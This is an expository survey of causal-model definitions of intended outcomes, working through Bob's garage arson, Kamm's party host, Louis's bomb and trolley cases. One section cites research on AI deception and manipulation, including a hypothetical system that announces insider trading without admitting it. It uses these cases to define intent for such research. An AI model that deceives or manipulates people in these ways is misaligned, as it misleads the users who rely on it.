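# Counterfactual definitions of intended outcomes in causal models, and the cases on which they disagree

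## Causal models, choices and the question of which outcomes are intended

An intended outcome of an action is one that the agent acted in order to bring about. Most actions also have other effects. Driving to work wears down the tyres, for example, but the driver makes the trip only to get to work. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over how to distinguish intended outcomes from other effects. More recently, computer scientists have tried to define the distinction mathematically, using causal models. They change one thing in a model of the situation and work out whether the agent would still have had a reason to act.

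*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which it does. Most people would say that Bob intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he caused and foresaw both. A good definition of intention should let us reach the same verdict from a description of the situation alone.

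### Three things called intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three uses of the word. The first is intention for the future. If Bob decides on Monday to burn the garage on Friday, he has that intention from Monday, before he acts on it. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats these intentions as plans, which people tend not to reconsider and which they fill in as they go (Bob still has to buy petrol). The second is acting intentionally, as opposed to, say, starting the fire by accidentally dropping a cigarette. The third is the intention with which someone acts, as when Bob burns the garage with the intention of collecting the money.

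The definitions concern the intention with which someone acts, which is easily confused with acting intentionally. The encyclopedia entry discusses a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house, and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisonous. On the view the entry presents, he poisons the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor wants the harm. By that reasoning, Bob may well have destroyed Alice's car intentionally, even though he did not light the fire with the intention of destroying it.

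*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes the legal distinction between direct intent, which covers what a person aims at, and oblique intent, which covers side effects the person knows to be virtually certain. In the standard example, someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths are not the purpose, but oblique intent can be enough for murder in English law. Alice's car has roughly the same role in Bob's plan as the passengers have in the bomber's. Ward and colleagues set out to capture only direct intent, so concluding that Bob did not intend the outcome does not clear him of blame. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), discusses the legal example and proposes a separate definition of oblique intent.

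### Why anyone wants this for artificial agents

Ashton wants a definition of intent for legal reasons. A learning algorithm might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though its owner never asked for it. The owner would like to build the algorithm so that it never intends the harm, and a prosecutor may want to know whether it did. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that nobody can take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. People can sometimes look inside an algorithm, but they need a definition of intent to know what to look for.

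Definitions of deception and manipulation also rely on intent. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to determine whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and another to determine whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks deceitful, but the system does not select the output for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov therefore includes intent to mislead in the definition of deceit. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also excludes accidental misleading, using Ward and colleagues' definition of intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists intent as one of four components of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm.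 Intent distinguishes a system that manipulates people systematically from one that does so by chance.

Some rules do not depend on intention. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European ban on manipulative techniques applies even when there is no intention to manipulate. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls consensus on a definition of intention an open problem and cites a well-known textbook on multiagent systems that described the attempt to reach one as "the road to hell".

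### Bob's garage as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations. Background variables get their values from outside the model, and each remaining variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. No variable can depend on itself, directly or through other variables. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version in which only the background variables are random, and their values determine all the others.

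Bob's model needs four ordinary variables and two background ones:

- D is 1 if Bob burns the garage and 0 if he does not.
- R is a background variable, 1 if the insurer honours claims.
- P is a background variable, 1 if Alice has parked beside the garage.
- I is 1 if Bob gets the payout. Its equation is I = D × R.
- C is 1 if the car burns. Its equation is C = D × P.
- U is Bob's utility, a number for how good the result is by his own standards.

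Ward and colleagues give no figures for the case. Suppose that the payout raises Bob's utility by 10, that arson lowers it by 2 (effort, risk and the lost garage together), and that what happens to the car (C) does not affect it. Then U = 10 × I − 2 × D.

A setting, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (whose definition comes up below) call a context, is one complete assignment of values to the background variables. Here there are four, since R and P can each be 0 or 1. A setting fixes everything except what Bob does. In the plain version of the story, R and P are both certain to be 1, so there is only one setting and the equations reduce to I = D and C = D.

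D has no equation because Bob chooses its value. A policy takes the equation's place by specifying what the agent does given what it observes. If Bob can see whether Alice has parked there, he has four policies: always burn, never burn, burn only when the car is there, and burn only when it is not. If he observes nothing, a policy is just an action.

When several settings are possible, the agent compares actions by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities in each setting, weighted by how probable the setting is. Suppose the insurer honours nine claims in ten. Burning the garage then gives Bob 8 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1, which averages to 7. Leaving it alone gives 0, so Bob burns it. He would prefer to burn it as long as the chance of payment was above one in five.

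### Setting a variable by hand

An intervention replaces a variable's equation so that the variable takes a chosen value, and leaves everything upstream as it was. This differs from learning the value. A neighbour who learns that the insurer paid can infer that the garage burned, since in this model the insurer pays only after a fire. But if somebody sets I to 1, the neighbour can infer nothing about the garage from the payment, because the intervention has cut the link between the fire and the money. Hammond and colleagues call setting a variable to a chosen value a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different one, such as "the insurer pays on the toss of a coin".

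With this in hand one can ask what the payout contributed to Bob's reasons. The calculation for the plain version runs as follows.

1. Solve the model for what Bob actually does. D = 1, so I = 1 and C = 1, and his utility is 10 − 2 = 8.
2. Take the value the payout had in that solution, which is 1, and replace the equation I = D with I = 1.
3. Change Bob's choice to D = 0 and solve again. The car survives, because C = D still holds. The payout stays at 1. His utility is 10 − 0 = 10.

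If the money is coming either way, Bob does better not to set the fire, with a payoff of ten rather than eight. The difference is the cost of the arson.

For the car, we restore the equation I = D and replace C = D with C = 1. If Bob does not burn the garage, the car is still wrecked, he gets no money, and his utility is 0. Burning the garage gives him a utility of 8, so he would still light the fire.

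| Bob's choice | Payout (I) | Car burns (C) | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns the garage | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Does not burn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not burn, payout set to paid | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Does not burn, car set to destroyed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third row describes a world in which an insurer pays for an undamaged garage. Bob need not think this likely; the row is included to separate the money from the fire's other effects. One way to pose the counterfactual question is to give the agent the outcome without the action, as here. Another is to take the outcome away, and the two methods sometimes give different answers. Agents with several motives complicate the question further, so the definitions fix sets of variables together.

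### Why utilities and beliefs enter

The equations for the money and the car don't determine what Bob would have done if the payout had been coming anyway. Nobody observed his choice in that situation because it never arose. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so Bob's choice can be predicted from his utilities.

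Causal facts alone cannot determine which outcomes are intended. A second Bob is rich and does not care about the money, but hates Alice enough to value the loss of her car at 10, so his utility is 10 × C − 2 × D. He lights the same fire, gets the same cheque and destroys the same car. If the car is set to destroyed, he now gets 10 for staying at home and 8 for burning. If the payout is set to paid, he gets 0 for staying at home and still gets 8 for burning. The destruction of the car is therefore now intended and the payout is not, which reverses the verdicts for the first Bob even though the equations for the money and the car are the same.

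Beliefs matter for a similar reason. Suppose the insurance lapsed last week and Bob has not opened the letter telling him so. In the true model R is 0 and the fire brings him −2, so it looks pointless, but in Bob's own model R is 1. Any sensible account should say that he burned the garage for the money, even though he was never going to get it. Intention is therefore normally judged using the agent's subjective model, which contains the variables, equations and probabilities as the agent takes them to be. Ashton notes that UK law is similar, in that a person can intend something impossible if they believed it was possible.

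Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent an agent by an epistemic state, which contains a utility function and a probability distribution. The distribution can cover different sets of equations as well as different settings, so it can also represent a Bob who is unsure how fire spreads. They test their account on the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he had no reason to think the pedestrian was his uncle, and given his beliefs he would have preferred not to hit anyone. So he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over that pedestrian.

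Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame differently. If a driver has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, they judge the driver's blameworthiness by what the driver ought to have believed, not by the driver's own probabilities.

All of this requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs. We can stipulate them for Bob, but a language model's are often implicit and hard to determine, as Carroll and colleagues point out. This is the main reason for using definitions based on behaviour instead.

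### Causing an outcome without intending it

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define an event as an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would not have happened had the event been different. In applying this test, one may hold some other variables at their actual values. The event must also have no unnecessary parts, so "he dropped a match and sneezed" is not a cause of a fire when dropping the match was enough.

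The definition of actual cause allows other variables to be held fixed so that it can handle backup causes. For example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have thrown if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken even without her throw. But if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw was an actual cause.

Bob's case needs no such help. The car burned, so Alice must have parked beside the garage, and P is 1. If we keep P at 1 and set D to 0, the car is intact, so Bob's fire was an actual cause of its destruction. The same steps show that the fire was an actual cause of the payout. Bob also expected both outcomes, so neither causation nor foresight distinguishes the money from the car. The comparison in the table does. A test for causation changes the choice and checks the outcome, while a test for intention fixes the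 outcome and checks whether the choice still makes sense.

An agent can cause the outcome it was trying to prevent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who believes that the only way to save a patient with lung cancer is to remove part of the lung. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The operation caused the death, and the doctor intended to operate and to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the patient to die.

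## Taking the outcome away versus guaranteeing it

Ward and colleagues introduce their definition of intention with an example in which Alice waters her plants and they grow. If the plants were guaranteed to grow anyway, Alice would no longer want to water them, so she waters them in order to make them grow. She also wouldn't water them if water did nothing for them, which leads to the same conclusion. These two tests agree for Alice, but they give different results for some agents.

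In the removal test, an outcome is intended if the agent would not have acted had the action not produced that outcome. To apply the test, we keep the action, set the outcome to the value it would have had under the alternative, and check whether the action is still better than the alternative. In the guarantee test, an outcome is intended if some alternative would have been at least as good had the outcome been guaranteed under it. To apply this test, we switch to the alternative, keep the outcome at its actual value, and compare the result with what the agent actually got.

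The calculations for Bob's garage used the guarantee test, but the removal test gives the same results. If Bob burns the garage and the insurer pays nothing, his utility is −2, which is worse than the 0 he gets by leaving it alone, so he intended to get the payout. If he burns it and Alice's car survives, he still gets 8, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

### Removal in the words, a guarantee in the formula

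Philosophers mostly use the removal test, which they call the Counterfactual Test. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) gives a similar definition, under which the bowler would not have thrown the ball if knocking down the pins had not been the aim. This definition removes the aim rather than the fall of the pins, so we would already need to know the aim to apply it, whereas the removal test only requires us to consider a world in which the ball rolls and the pins stay up.

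Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also describe their idea as taking the outcome away. The conference version of their paper mentions asking whether the agent would still have acted if the outcome had not occurred. But their formula, which they apply to minimal sets of outcomes, guarantees the outcomes by holding them at the values the action gave them while moving the agent to a different action. Ashton also explains the formula as a guarantee, saying that the agent would prefer the other action if that action otherwise produced the same effect.

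It is easy to switch from one test to the other without noticing, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's informal version is about an action that has "no impact" on the outcome. An action has no impact on an outcome that will happen regardless, or on one that cannot happen. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb that would kill his cousin Rufus. They suggest that the bomb might make no difference to Rufus because he is about to die of a heart attack, or because he is wearing a bomb-proof vest. The heart attack guarantees his death, whereas the vest rules it out. Treating them as equivalent causes no problem in this example, because Louis's utility is a sum in which each death contributes a fixed amount.

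### Why the tests agree when benefits add up

Suppose an agent can act or not act. Acting brings several separate benefits with a total value of V, and a loss of c that is the same whichever benefits arrive. Not acting is worth 0. The agent acts, so V is greater than c. One of the benefits is worth v.

1. For the removal test, take that benefit away. Acting is now worth V − v − c. The agent no longer has a reason to act if this is 0 or less, which means that V − v ≤ c.
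2. For the guarantee test, supply the benefit without the action. Not acting is now worth v, and acting is still worth V − c. Not acting is at least as good if v ≥ V − c, which rearranges to V − v ≤ c.

Under both tests, an outcome is intended exactly when the benefits other than that outcome do not exceed the cost of the action. Bob's arson has a cost of 2. The benefits other than the payout come to 0, so he intended to get the payout. The benefits other than the car's destruction come to 10, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

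The proof needs a rule for whether the agent acts when the remaining benefits exactly equal the cost, which leaves the agent indifferent. The full version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper requires the alternative to become at least as good, as we do here, while the conference version requires it to become better. The tests agree under either rule, provided that both use the same one.

The important assumption is that the benefit is worth v whether or not the agent acts. If that assumption fails, an outcome can have one value when the agent acts and another when it doesn't. Let g be how much better the action is overall than the alternative. Under the removal test, an outcome is intended if its value with the action is at least g. Under the guarantee test, it is intended if its value without the action is at least g. The tests therefore disagree exactly when only one of these values is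 at least g.

### A host who would not clean up alone

The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a case of this kind in her 2007 book *Intricate Ethics*. In Liao's retelling (*The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, 2008), a host gives a party in order to have fun. The party will leave a big mess, and the host would not give it if that meant cleaning up alone, but the guests will feel indebted and help. Kamm holds that the host gives the party because the guests will help, but not in order to get them to help.

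Kamm gives no numbers for the story. Suppose the fun is worth 10, the mess −12, and the help 8 if there is a mess and 0 otherwise. The party is then worth 10 − 12 + 8 = 6, and having no party is worth 0.

Without the help, the party is worth −2, so the host would cancel it. The host therefore intends the help according to the removal test. For the guarantee test, suppose the friends come to clean even though there has been no party. This is worth 0 because there is nothing to clean, and 0 is less than 6. According to this test, the host does not intend the help, which agrees with Kamm's verdict.

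Whether the tests disagree depends on how much the host enjoys parties. If the fun were worth 15, the host would give the party even without help, since 15 − 12 = 3, and the help would not count as intended under either test. With these values for the mess and the help, the tests disagree when the fun is worth more than 4 and at most 12.

The guarantee test also gives the right result in a contrasting case from Liao, in which someone running for the board of a country club throws a party so that friends will feel indebted and vote for them. If the friends were going to feel indebted anyway, the candidate could get the votes without the trouble of a party, so the indebtedness counts as intended.

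### A runner who wants to win by running

Although the guarantee test does better on the party example, it goes wrong for a runner who wants to win a race by running it. Winning this way adds 10 to the runner's utility, and the effort subtracts 2. If the runner stayed at home and the organisers awarded the title anyway, perhaps because everyone else had been disqualified, the title would add only 1.

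The runner runs, wins and gets 8. Running without winning is worth −2, so the runner intends to win under the removal test. The guarantee test compares an unearned title, worth 1, with the 8 from running and winning. The runner would still run, so winning does not count as intended. This result is wrong, because the runner ran in order to win.

| Outcome | Acts | Acts, outcome removed | Does not act | Does not act, outcome guaranteed | Intended on removal test? | Intended on guarantee test? |
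|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's payout | 8 | −2 | 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's car burns | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Guests' help | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Runner's win | 8 | −2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |

The difficulty gets worse if we change the runner's figures slightly, so that winning by running is worth 8 and an unearned title is worth nothing. The runner's four utilities are then 6, −2, 0 and 0, the same as the host's. Any rule that uses only these four numbers must therefore classify the win and the help the same way, although the runner surely intends to win and the host, if Kamm is right, does not intend to be helped.

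One repair is to make "winning by running" a separate variable and assign the 10 to it. Setting that variable to 1 while the runner stays at home gives 10, which is more than 8, so winning by running counts as intended. But this situation is impossible, because nobody can win by running without running, whereas an insurer paying for an undamaged garage is only unlikely. The repair also gives the wrong verdict on the party. If "guests clean up after a party" becomes a variable worth 8, guaranteeing it without a party gives 8, which is more than 6, so the host now counts as intending the help. The result of the guarantee test therefore depends on which variables the modeller chooses.

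### Kamm's version of the removal test

Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, defends a weaker form of the removal test before criticising it. The Genocide Convention covers acts committed with intent to destroy a group as such, and she wants a way to tell whether an attack with a military purpose also had that intent. Suppose a state plans to bomb enemy combatants, expects civilians to die as well, and then learns that they will not. By this test, the state intended the civilian deaths if the news gives it some reason to call off the attack or switch to an equally effective target where civilians would die, and merely foresaw them if the news makes no difference.

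The ordinary removal test counts an outcome as intended only if the agent would give up the action without it, whereas Kamm's version requires only that the agent would lose some reason to act. A state could therefore have intended civilian deaths even if its military reasons were enough for it to go ahead without them. Kamm uses this to argue that a real military aim does not rule out a genocidal one. As evidence of a genocidal aim, she suggests that a state might repeatedly pass over attacks that would spare the group in favour of others that are no more effective militarily but would help to destroy it. Failing that, records might show officials treating the group's survival as a drawback of a plan. Without such records, reasons that did not change the decision are hard to detect.

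In terms of utility, Kamm's version counts an outcome as intended whenever removing it lowers the action's value at all. This helps with agents who have several motives, but it also counts outcomes that are merely a welcome bonus. Suppose seeing Alice's car burn would please Bob slightly, adding 1 unit of utility. He would light the fire for the insurance money alone, so on the ordinary removal test he does not intend to destroy the car. But given two equally profitable fires, he would choose the one that reached the car, so on Kamm's version he does intend to destroy it. We might well say he intended to burn the car if he really had that choice, but this is much less clear if there was only one fire to light.

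Kamm has a different objection to the removal test. Suppose bombing a military facility will also kill civilians, and the community will be too busy grieving to rebuild the facility quickly. The attack would be pointless if the community could rebuild quickly, so the attackers would call it off if no civilians would die. The removal test therefore implies that they intend the deaths. Kamm thinks this is wrong. On her view, the attackers bomb because the deaths will occur, but not in order to cause them. She compares them to someone who decides to go on living because they will not be in pain. The absence of pain is a condition of going on, but it need not be what the person lives for.

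Kamm avoids this problem by also asking what the attackers would do if they destroyed the facility and then discovered that the civilians had survived. If they would not take further steps to make sure the civilians died, even if doing so were easy, safe and undetectable, she concludes that they did not intend the deaths. The guarantee test gives the same result without the extra question, because if the civilians died but nobody bombed the facility, it would still be standing and the attackers would have gained nothing.

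### Because of an effect, or in order to produce it

Liao doubts that an unwillingness to take further steps shows a lack of intention. In Liao's example, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts at a party. You know that he is fatally allergic to them, but he doesn't. You pass the tray, but if he decided not to eat the nuts, you would not try to kill him in any other way. Liao says that you still intend to kill him, and this seems right. People can be willing to exploit an opportunity but have scruples about creating another one. Liao was answering an earlier version of Kamm's argument, but the same reply can be made to Kamm's 2025 question.

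The extra question is also of little use for agents who only maximise utility, as the agents in these definitions do. Once the party has left a mess, help is worth 8 to the hosts. If the guests started to leave, utility-maximising hosts would take any further step that reduced their utility by less than 8, such as asking the guests to stay. So the question cannot show that the hosts did not intend the help. Attackers who cared only about keeping the facility out of action would likewise take the easy, undetectable step. Kamm's question can distinguish her two kinds of acting only if the agent objects to pursuing the effect as such, and the utilities in the party case include no such objection.

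Kamm uses the same distinction for a variant of the trolley problem called Loop. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards them, but it will hit one person on that track, which will stop it. Kamm says the bystander diverts the trolley because it will hit the one, not in order to hit him. If each death counts as −1, diverting gives −1 and doing nothing gives −5. If diverting did not result in the one being hit, the trolley would come round and kill the five, so diverting would be no better than doing nothing. The bystander therefore intends to hit him on the removal test. If he were hit without the trolley being diverted, the five would still die and the total would be −6, so the bystander does not intend to hit him on the guarantee test.

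By contrast, hitting a person who is pushed in front of the trolley is intended on both tests, because if he were hit without anyone pushing him, the trolley would stop and only one person would die. The guarantee test therefore distinguishes Loop from pushing, as Kamm wants.

Whether that counts in its favour depends on the bystander's aim. On Kamm's account, the aim is to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front. Diverting it creates a new threat from behind, and the person on the loop removes that threat, as the guests clean up the mess. Liao finds this aim implausible, because being hit from behind is just as deadly. Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, shares this doubt and adds that, with someone on the loop, the five were never in danger from behind. A reader of the post, Harrison Lee, replied that the host likewise knows the mess will be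 cleaned up, and imagined guests who feel so indebted that they never make a mess. Lee's reply saves the comparison between the cases, but it does not make the frontal collision a sensible thing to care about. If the aim is just to save the five, hitting the one is a means to it, and the guarantee test misses this, as it misses the runner's win, because the outcome is useful only in combination with the action.

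The best defence of the removal test is to treat it as a necessary condition for intending an effect, not a sufficient one, as Markoc does in a 2016 doctoral thesis. The guests' help can then pass the test without being intended, so the party is no longer a counterexample. To handle several motives, the condition has to be Kamm's "some reason" version, since an agent with two adequate motives would still act if either one were removed. Even then, the condition can only show that an outcome is not intended, and a definition must also show which outcomes are. Markoc suspects that some other test would do better but does not know what it would look like.

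Some philosophers argue that passing the removal test is not even necessary for an outcome to be intended, because the test misses harm intended as a means. A terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy and end the war. If the war miraculously ended and the civilians lived, the bomber would be delighted, so it seems that the deaths were not intended. Markoc answers that such a bomber may have intended only to bomb the civilians, without caring whether they died, but admits that this relies on a controversial view of intending. A simpler answer is that setting the deaths to zero in a causal model leaves the later equations in place, so the enemy is not demoralised, the war goes on and the bombing achieves nothing. The deaths therefore pass the removal test. The objectors get the opposite result only by making a second intervention that guarantees victory.

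## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: minimal sets of variables and the best outcome

An agent with two adequate motives may seem to intend nothing if we apply the removal test or the guarantee test to one outcome at a time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by looking for a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would leave the agent with no reason to prefer the action. They treat every outcome in such a set as one the agent was trying to affect.

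### An earlier definition, built to explain moral judgments

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) had already defined intention in much the same way. It uses influence diagrams, which are graphs with separate kinds of node for decisions, uncertain events and utilities. It defines an agent's intention as a minimal set of nodes that, if fixed, would give some other action at least as high an expected utility as the one the agent chose.

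They wanted to explain how people judge moral dilemmas. An onlooker who sees a stranger pull a lever does not know what the stranger wants or believes. But if the onlooker assumes that the stranger is rational, the pull is evidence about both, and the stranger's intention follows from them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used a model of this kind to explain people's judgments about intention and permissibility in classic and new trolley problems. Participants found pulling the lever more permissible when more people were on the main track. When only one person was on the main track, participants were more willing to permit the pull if that person was the agent's brother than if it was a stranger.

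Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take these results as evidence that people consider the agent's utilities. That seems right, but the results would fit any definition of intention that uses utilities, including the removal test, so they are not evidence for minimal sets in particular.

The 2018 definition replaces influence diagrams with structural causal models, which Halpern and Pearl had already used to define actual causes. It also lets the modeller choose the reference set, which contains the alternatives to compare with the chosen action, whereas the earlier approach used every other available action.

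### Intending to affect a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define when an agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives, and when the agent intends to bring about a particular value of it, such as the patient living.

The definition of intending to affect uses EU(a), the expected utility of an action a, and EU(a′; O ← a), the expected utility of a different action a′ when, in each setting, we fix the variables in O at the values a would have given them. It also uses a reference set, REF(a), which often contains only the default action of doing nothing.

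The agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if there is some set O′ that includes all of O and meets two conditions:

1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; O′ ← a) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
2. EU(a) > EU(a′; O\* ← a) for every a′ in REF(a) and every proper subset O\* of O′.

In words, if the variables in O′ are fixed at the values that the action would give them, some alternative is at least as good as the action. Fixing only some of those variables is not enough.

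Bob's arson shows how this works when the outcome is uncertain. If the insurer honours nine claims in ten, burning the garage is worth 7 to him and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he left the garage alone but still got the payout in exactly those settings in which the fire would have earned it, he would get 10 with probability 0.9, which is worth 9. This is more than 7, so the payout meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because its only proper subset is the empty set, and with nothing fixed, leaving the garage alone is worth 0. So Bob intends to affect the payout.

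The empty set is a proper subset of every other set, so the second condition always requires the action to beat every alternative in the reference set before we fix anything. The definition therefore applies only to agents who choose well given their own beliefs and preferences. Suppose the insurer honours only one claim in ten. Burning the garage is then worth −1, and if Bob knows this, he shouldn't burn it. If he burns it anyway out of impatience, the definition implies that he intended nothing by it, although he clearly did it for the money.

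Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximise expected utility, but do not insist that this is the right rule. In the conference version of their paper, they suggest trying the definitions with other rules, such as choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. They also concede that real agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities ready to look up. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, drop the assumption of rationality. They represent an agent by a rule that sets its action according to what would have happened had the agent not intervened. The rule need not be a good one, so it can describe agents with biases or limited computing power.

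### Louis's bomb and the need for sets

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's main example, Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella, and it will kill them both.

They give Louis two utility functions. In one, Rufus's death is worth 100 to him and Sibella's is worth nothing. In the other, each death is worth 50. Going to jail would lower his utility by 200 in either case, but we assume he is sure nobody will catch him. Planting the bomb then gives him a utility of 100 under both functions. The table gives his utility if he does not plant the bomb but we guarantee some of its effects.

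| Guaranteed without the bomb | Rufus's death worth 100, Sibella's 0 | Each death worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

When each death is worth 50, guaranteeing one of them gives Louis 50 without the bomb and 100 with it, so he would still plant it. Not planting it is worth 100 only if both deaths are guaranteed, so the pair is a minimal set, and Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies. The definition refers to a larger set O′ that includes the variable in question because Rufus's death passes the guarantee test only as part of the pair.

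When Louis cares only about Rufus, the pair also reaches 100, but Rufus's death does so by itself, so the pair is not minimal. No minimal set contains Sibella's death, so Louis does not intend to affect whether she dies. Without the minimality requirement, we could add any side effect to a set that already passes, and the definition would then imply that Louis intends to ruin the tablecloth.

Ashton applies both the 2015 and the 2018 definitions to the owner who bombs a plane for the insurance. Neither definition counts the deaths of the passengers and crew as directly intended, for the same reason that Sibella's death is not.

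Pairs also matter when an agent wants one effect for the sake of another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner change the ordinary trolley problem, in which the side track does not loop back, so that the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. They conclude that an agent who pulls the lever intends both to kill him and to save the five. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever gives −1, because only the man dies, and leaving it alone gives −15. If the agent leaves the lever alone but the five survive anyway, the man still kills his ten victims, for a total of −10. If the man dies anyway, the five still die, for a total of −6. Only guaranteeing both the man's death and the survival of the five gives −1, the same as pulling the lever, so both belong to a minimal set.

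Searching through sets of variables is slow in general. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is Σ₂ᴾ-complete (thought to be harder than NP-complete), though it becomes tractable if we cap the number of outcomes in a set.

### Small motives and welcome bonuses

Minimal sets also give an answer in the case of Bob's spite, which caused trouble for Kamm's version of the removal test. If Bob gets 1 unit of pleasure from watching Alice's car burn, the fire is worth 9 to him. The payout without the fire would be worth 10, so the payout by itself is a minimal set. The car belongs to no minimal set, so Bob does not intend to destroy it.

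Now suppose that arson costs Bob only 0.5, so the fire is worth 10.5 to him. A guaranteed payout of 10 is no longer enough to keep him at home. Guaranteeing both the payout and the burnt car would give him 11, which is enough, so the two form a minimal set and Bob intends to affect both.

It is sensible that cheaper petrol can change what Bob intends. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would not burn the garage just to see the car destroyed when arson costs 2, since the sight is worth only 1 to him. He would when arson costs 0.5, so in that case the sight is enough to motivate him once the money is guaranteed. At the higher cost it is only a bonus. This is a better place to draw the line than Kamm's version, which counts the car as intended however small Bob's pleasure is compared with the trouble of lighting the fire.

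An agent can have more than one minimal set. Suppose someone takes a job for the pay, the colleagues and the short commute, each worth 3, and the work itself is worth −4, so the job is worth 5 overall. Without the job, any one benefit gives only 3, but any two give 6. Each of the three pairs is therefore a minimal set, and since every benefit belongs to at least one pair, the person intends to get all three. The ordinary removal test finds that none of them is intended, because the job would still be worth 2 with any one of them missing.

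These results depend on guaranteeing the outcomes, which can create difficulties that minimal sets do not remove. For example, the runner who wants to win by running still does not count as intending to win, because the race has no other effect to add to the set.

### What changes when options tie

The definition above comes from the longer version of the paper, in which a tie satisfies the first condition. The conference version does not accept a tie, so its minimality condition requires only that the chosen action be at least as good as the alternatives when we fix a smaller set.

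The difference affects Louis if he faces no risk of jail and making the bomb has no other downside. The bomb is then worth 100, and both deaths without the bomb are also worth 100. The pair of deaths satisfies the definition in the longer version but not in the conference version, under which Louis intends neither death. If making the bomb lowers his utility by even 1 unit, the bomb is worth 99 and the two versions agree. Most actions have some downside, so this is mainly a reason to include it in the model.

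The conference version handles ties between the original options better. Suppose a diner can order apple pie or pear tart, each worth 5, and orders the pie. In the conference version, the diner intends to get the pie, because ordering the tart is strictly better only once the pie is guaranteed, when the diner gets both and the total is 10. In the longer version, the tart only has to be as good as the pie, and it already is with nothing fixed. The empty set therefore passes, so no larger set can be minimal and the diner intends nothing by ordering.

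Ignoring the empty set would not repair the longer version, because anything would then count as intended. If we fix the weather, the tart is still as good as the pie, so the diner would count as intending to affect the weather by ordering dessert.

The versions also differ on whether the reference set may contain the chosen action itself. The conference version allows this, which is harmless because an action is never strictly better than itself. The longer version excludes the chosen action, because every set of variables would satisfy the condition if the action were compared with itself. Both versions define intending to bring about a value in the same way.

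### The loop track again

A tie also appears in one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own examples, the trolley problem with a loop. Their model has one variable for whether the trolley hits the man on the side track, another for whether he dies, and a third for whether the trolley stops before it reaches the five people. If the trolley hits the man, he dies and the trolley stops.

Again, count each death as −1. Pulling the lever gives −1 and leaving it alone gives −5. Now leave the lever alone and fix one variable at a time:

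- If the trolley hits the man, he dies and it stops. The total is −1.
- If the man dies without being hit, the five die too. The total is −6.
- If the trolley stops by itself, nobody dies. The total is 0.

The agent therefore intends to affect whether the trolley stops and whether it hits the man, but not whether he dies. If the hit is held fixed, not pulling the lever is only as good as pulling it, with a utility of −1 each. So in the conference version, the hit counts as intended only if pulling the lever itself slightly lowers utility.

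This differs from the earlier calculation for Loop, in which the guarantee test did not count hitting the man as intended. That calculation assumed that stopping the trolley takes both a diversion and a hit, so a hit without a diversion left the five to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the hit is enough. The two sets of equations differ only in the case where the trolley hits the man without being diverted. That case is impossible, since the trolley cannot reach him unless someone diverts it, but the guarantee test depends on it. If the variable means that this trolley hits the man, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's equation seems more natural, because a trolley that has hit him has stopped.

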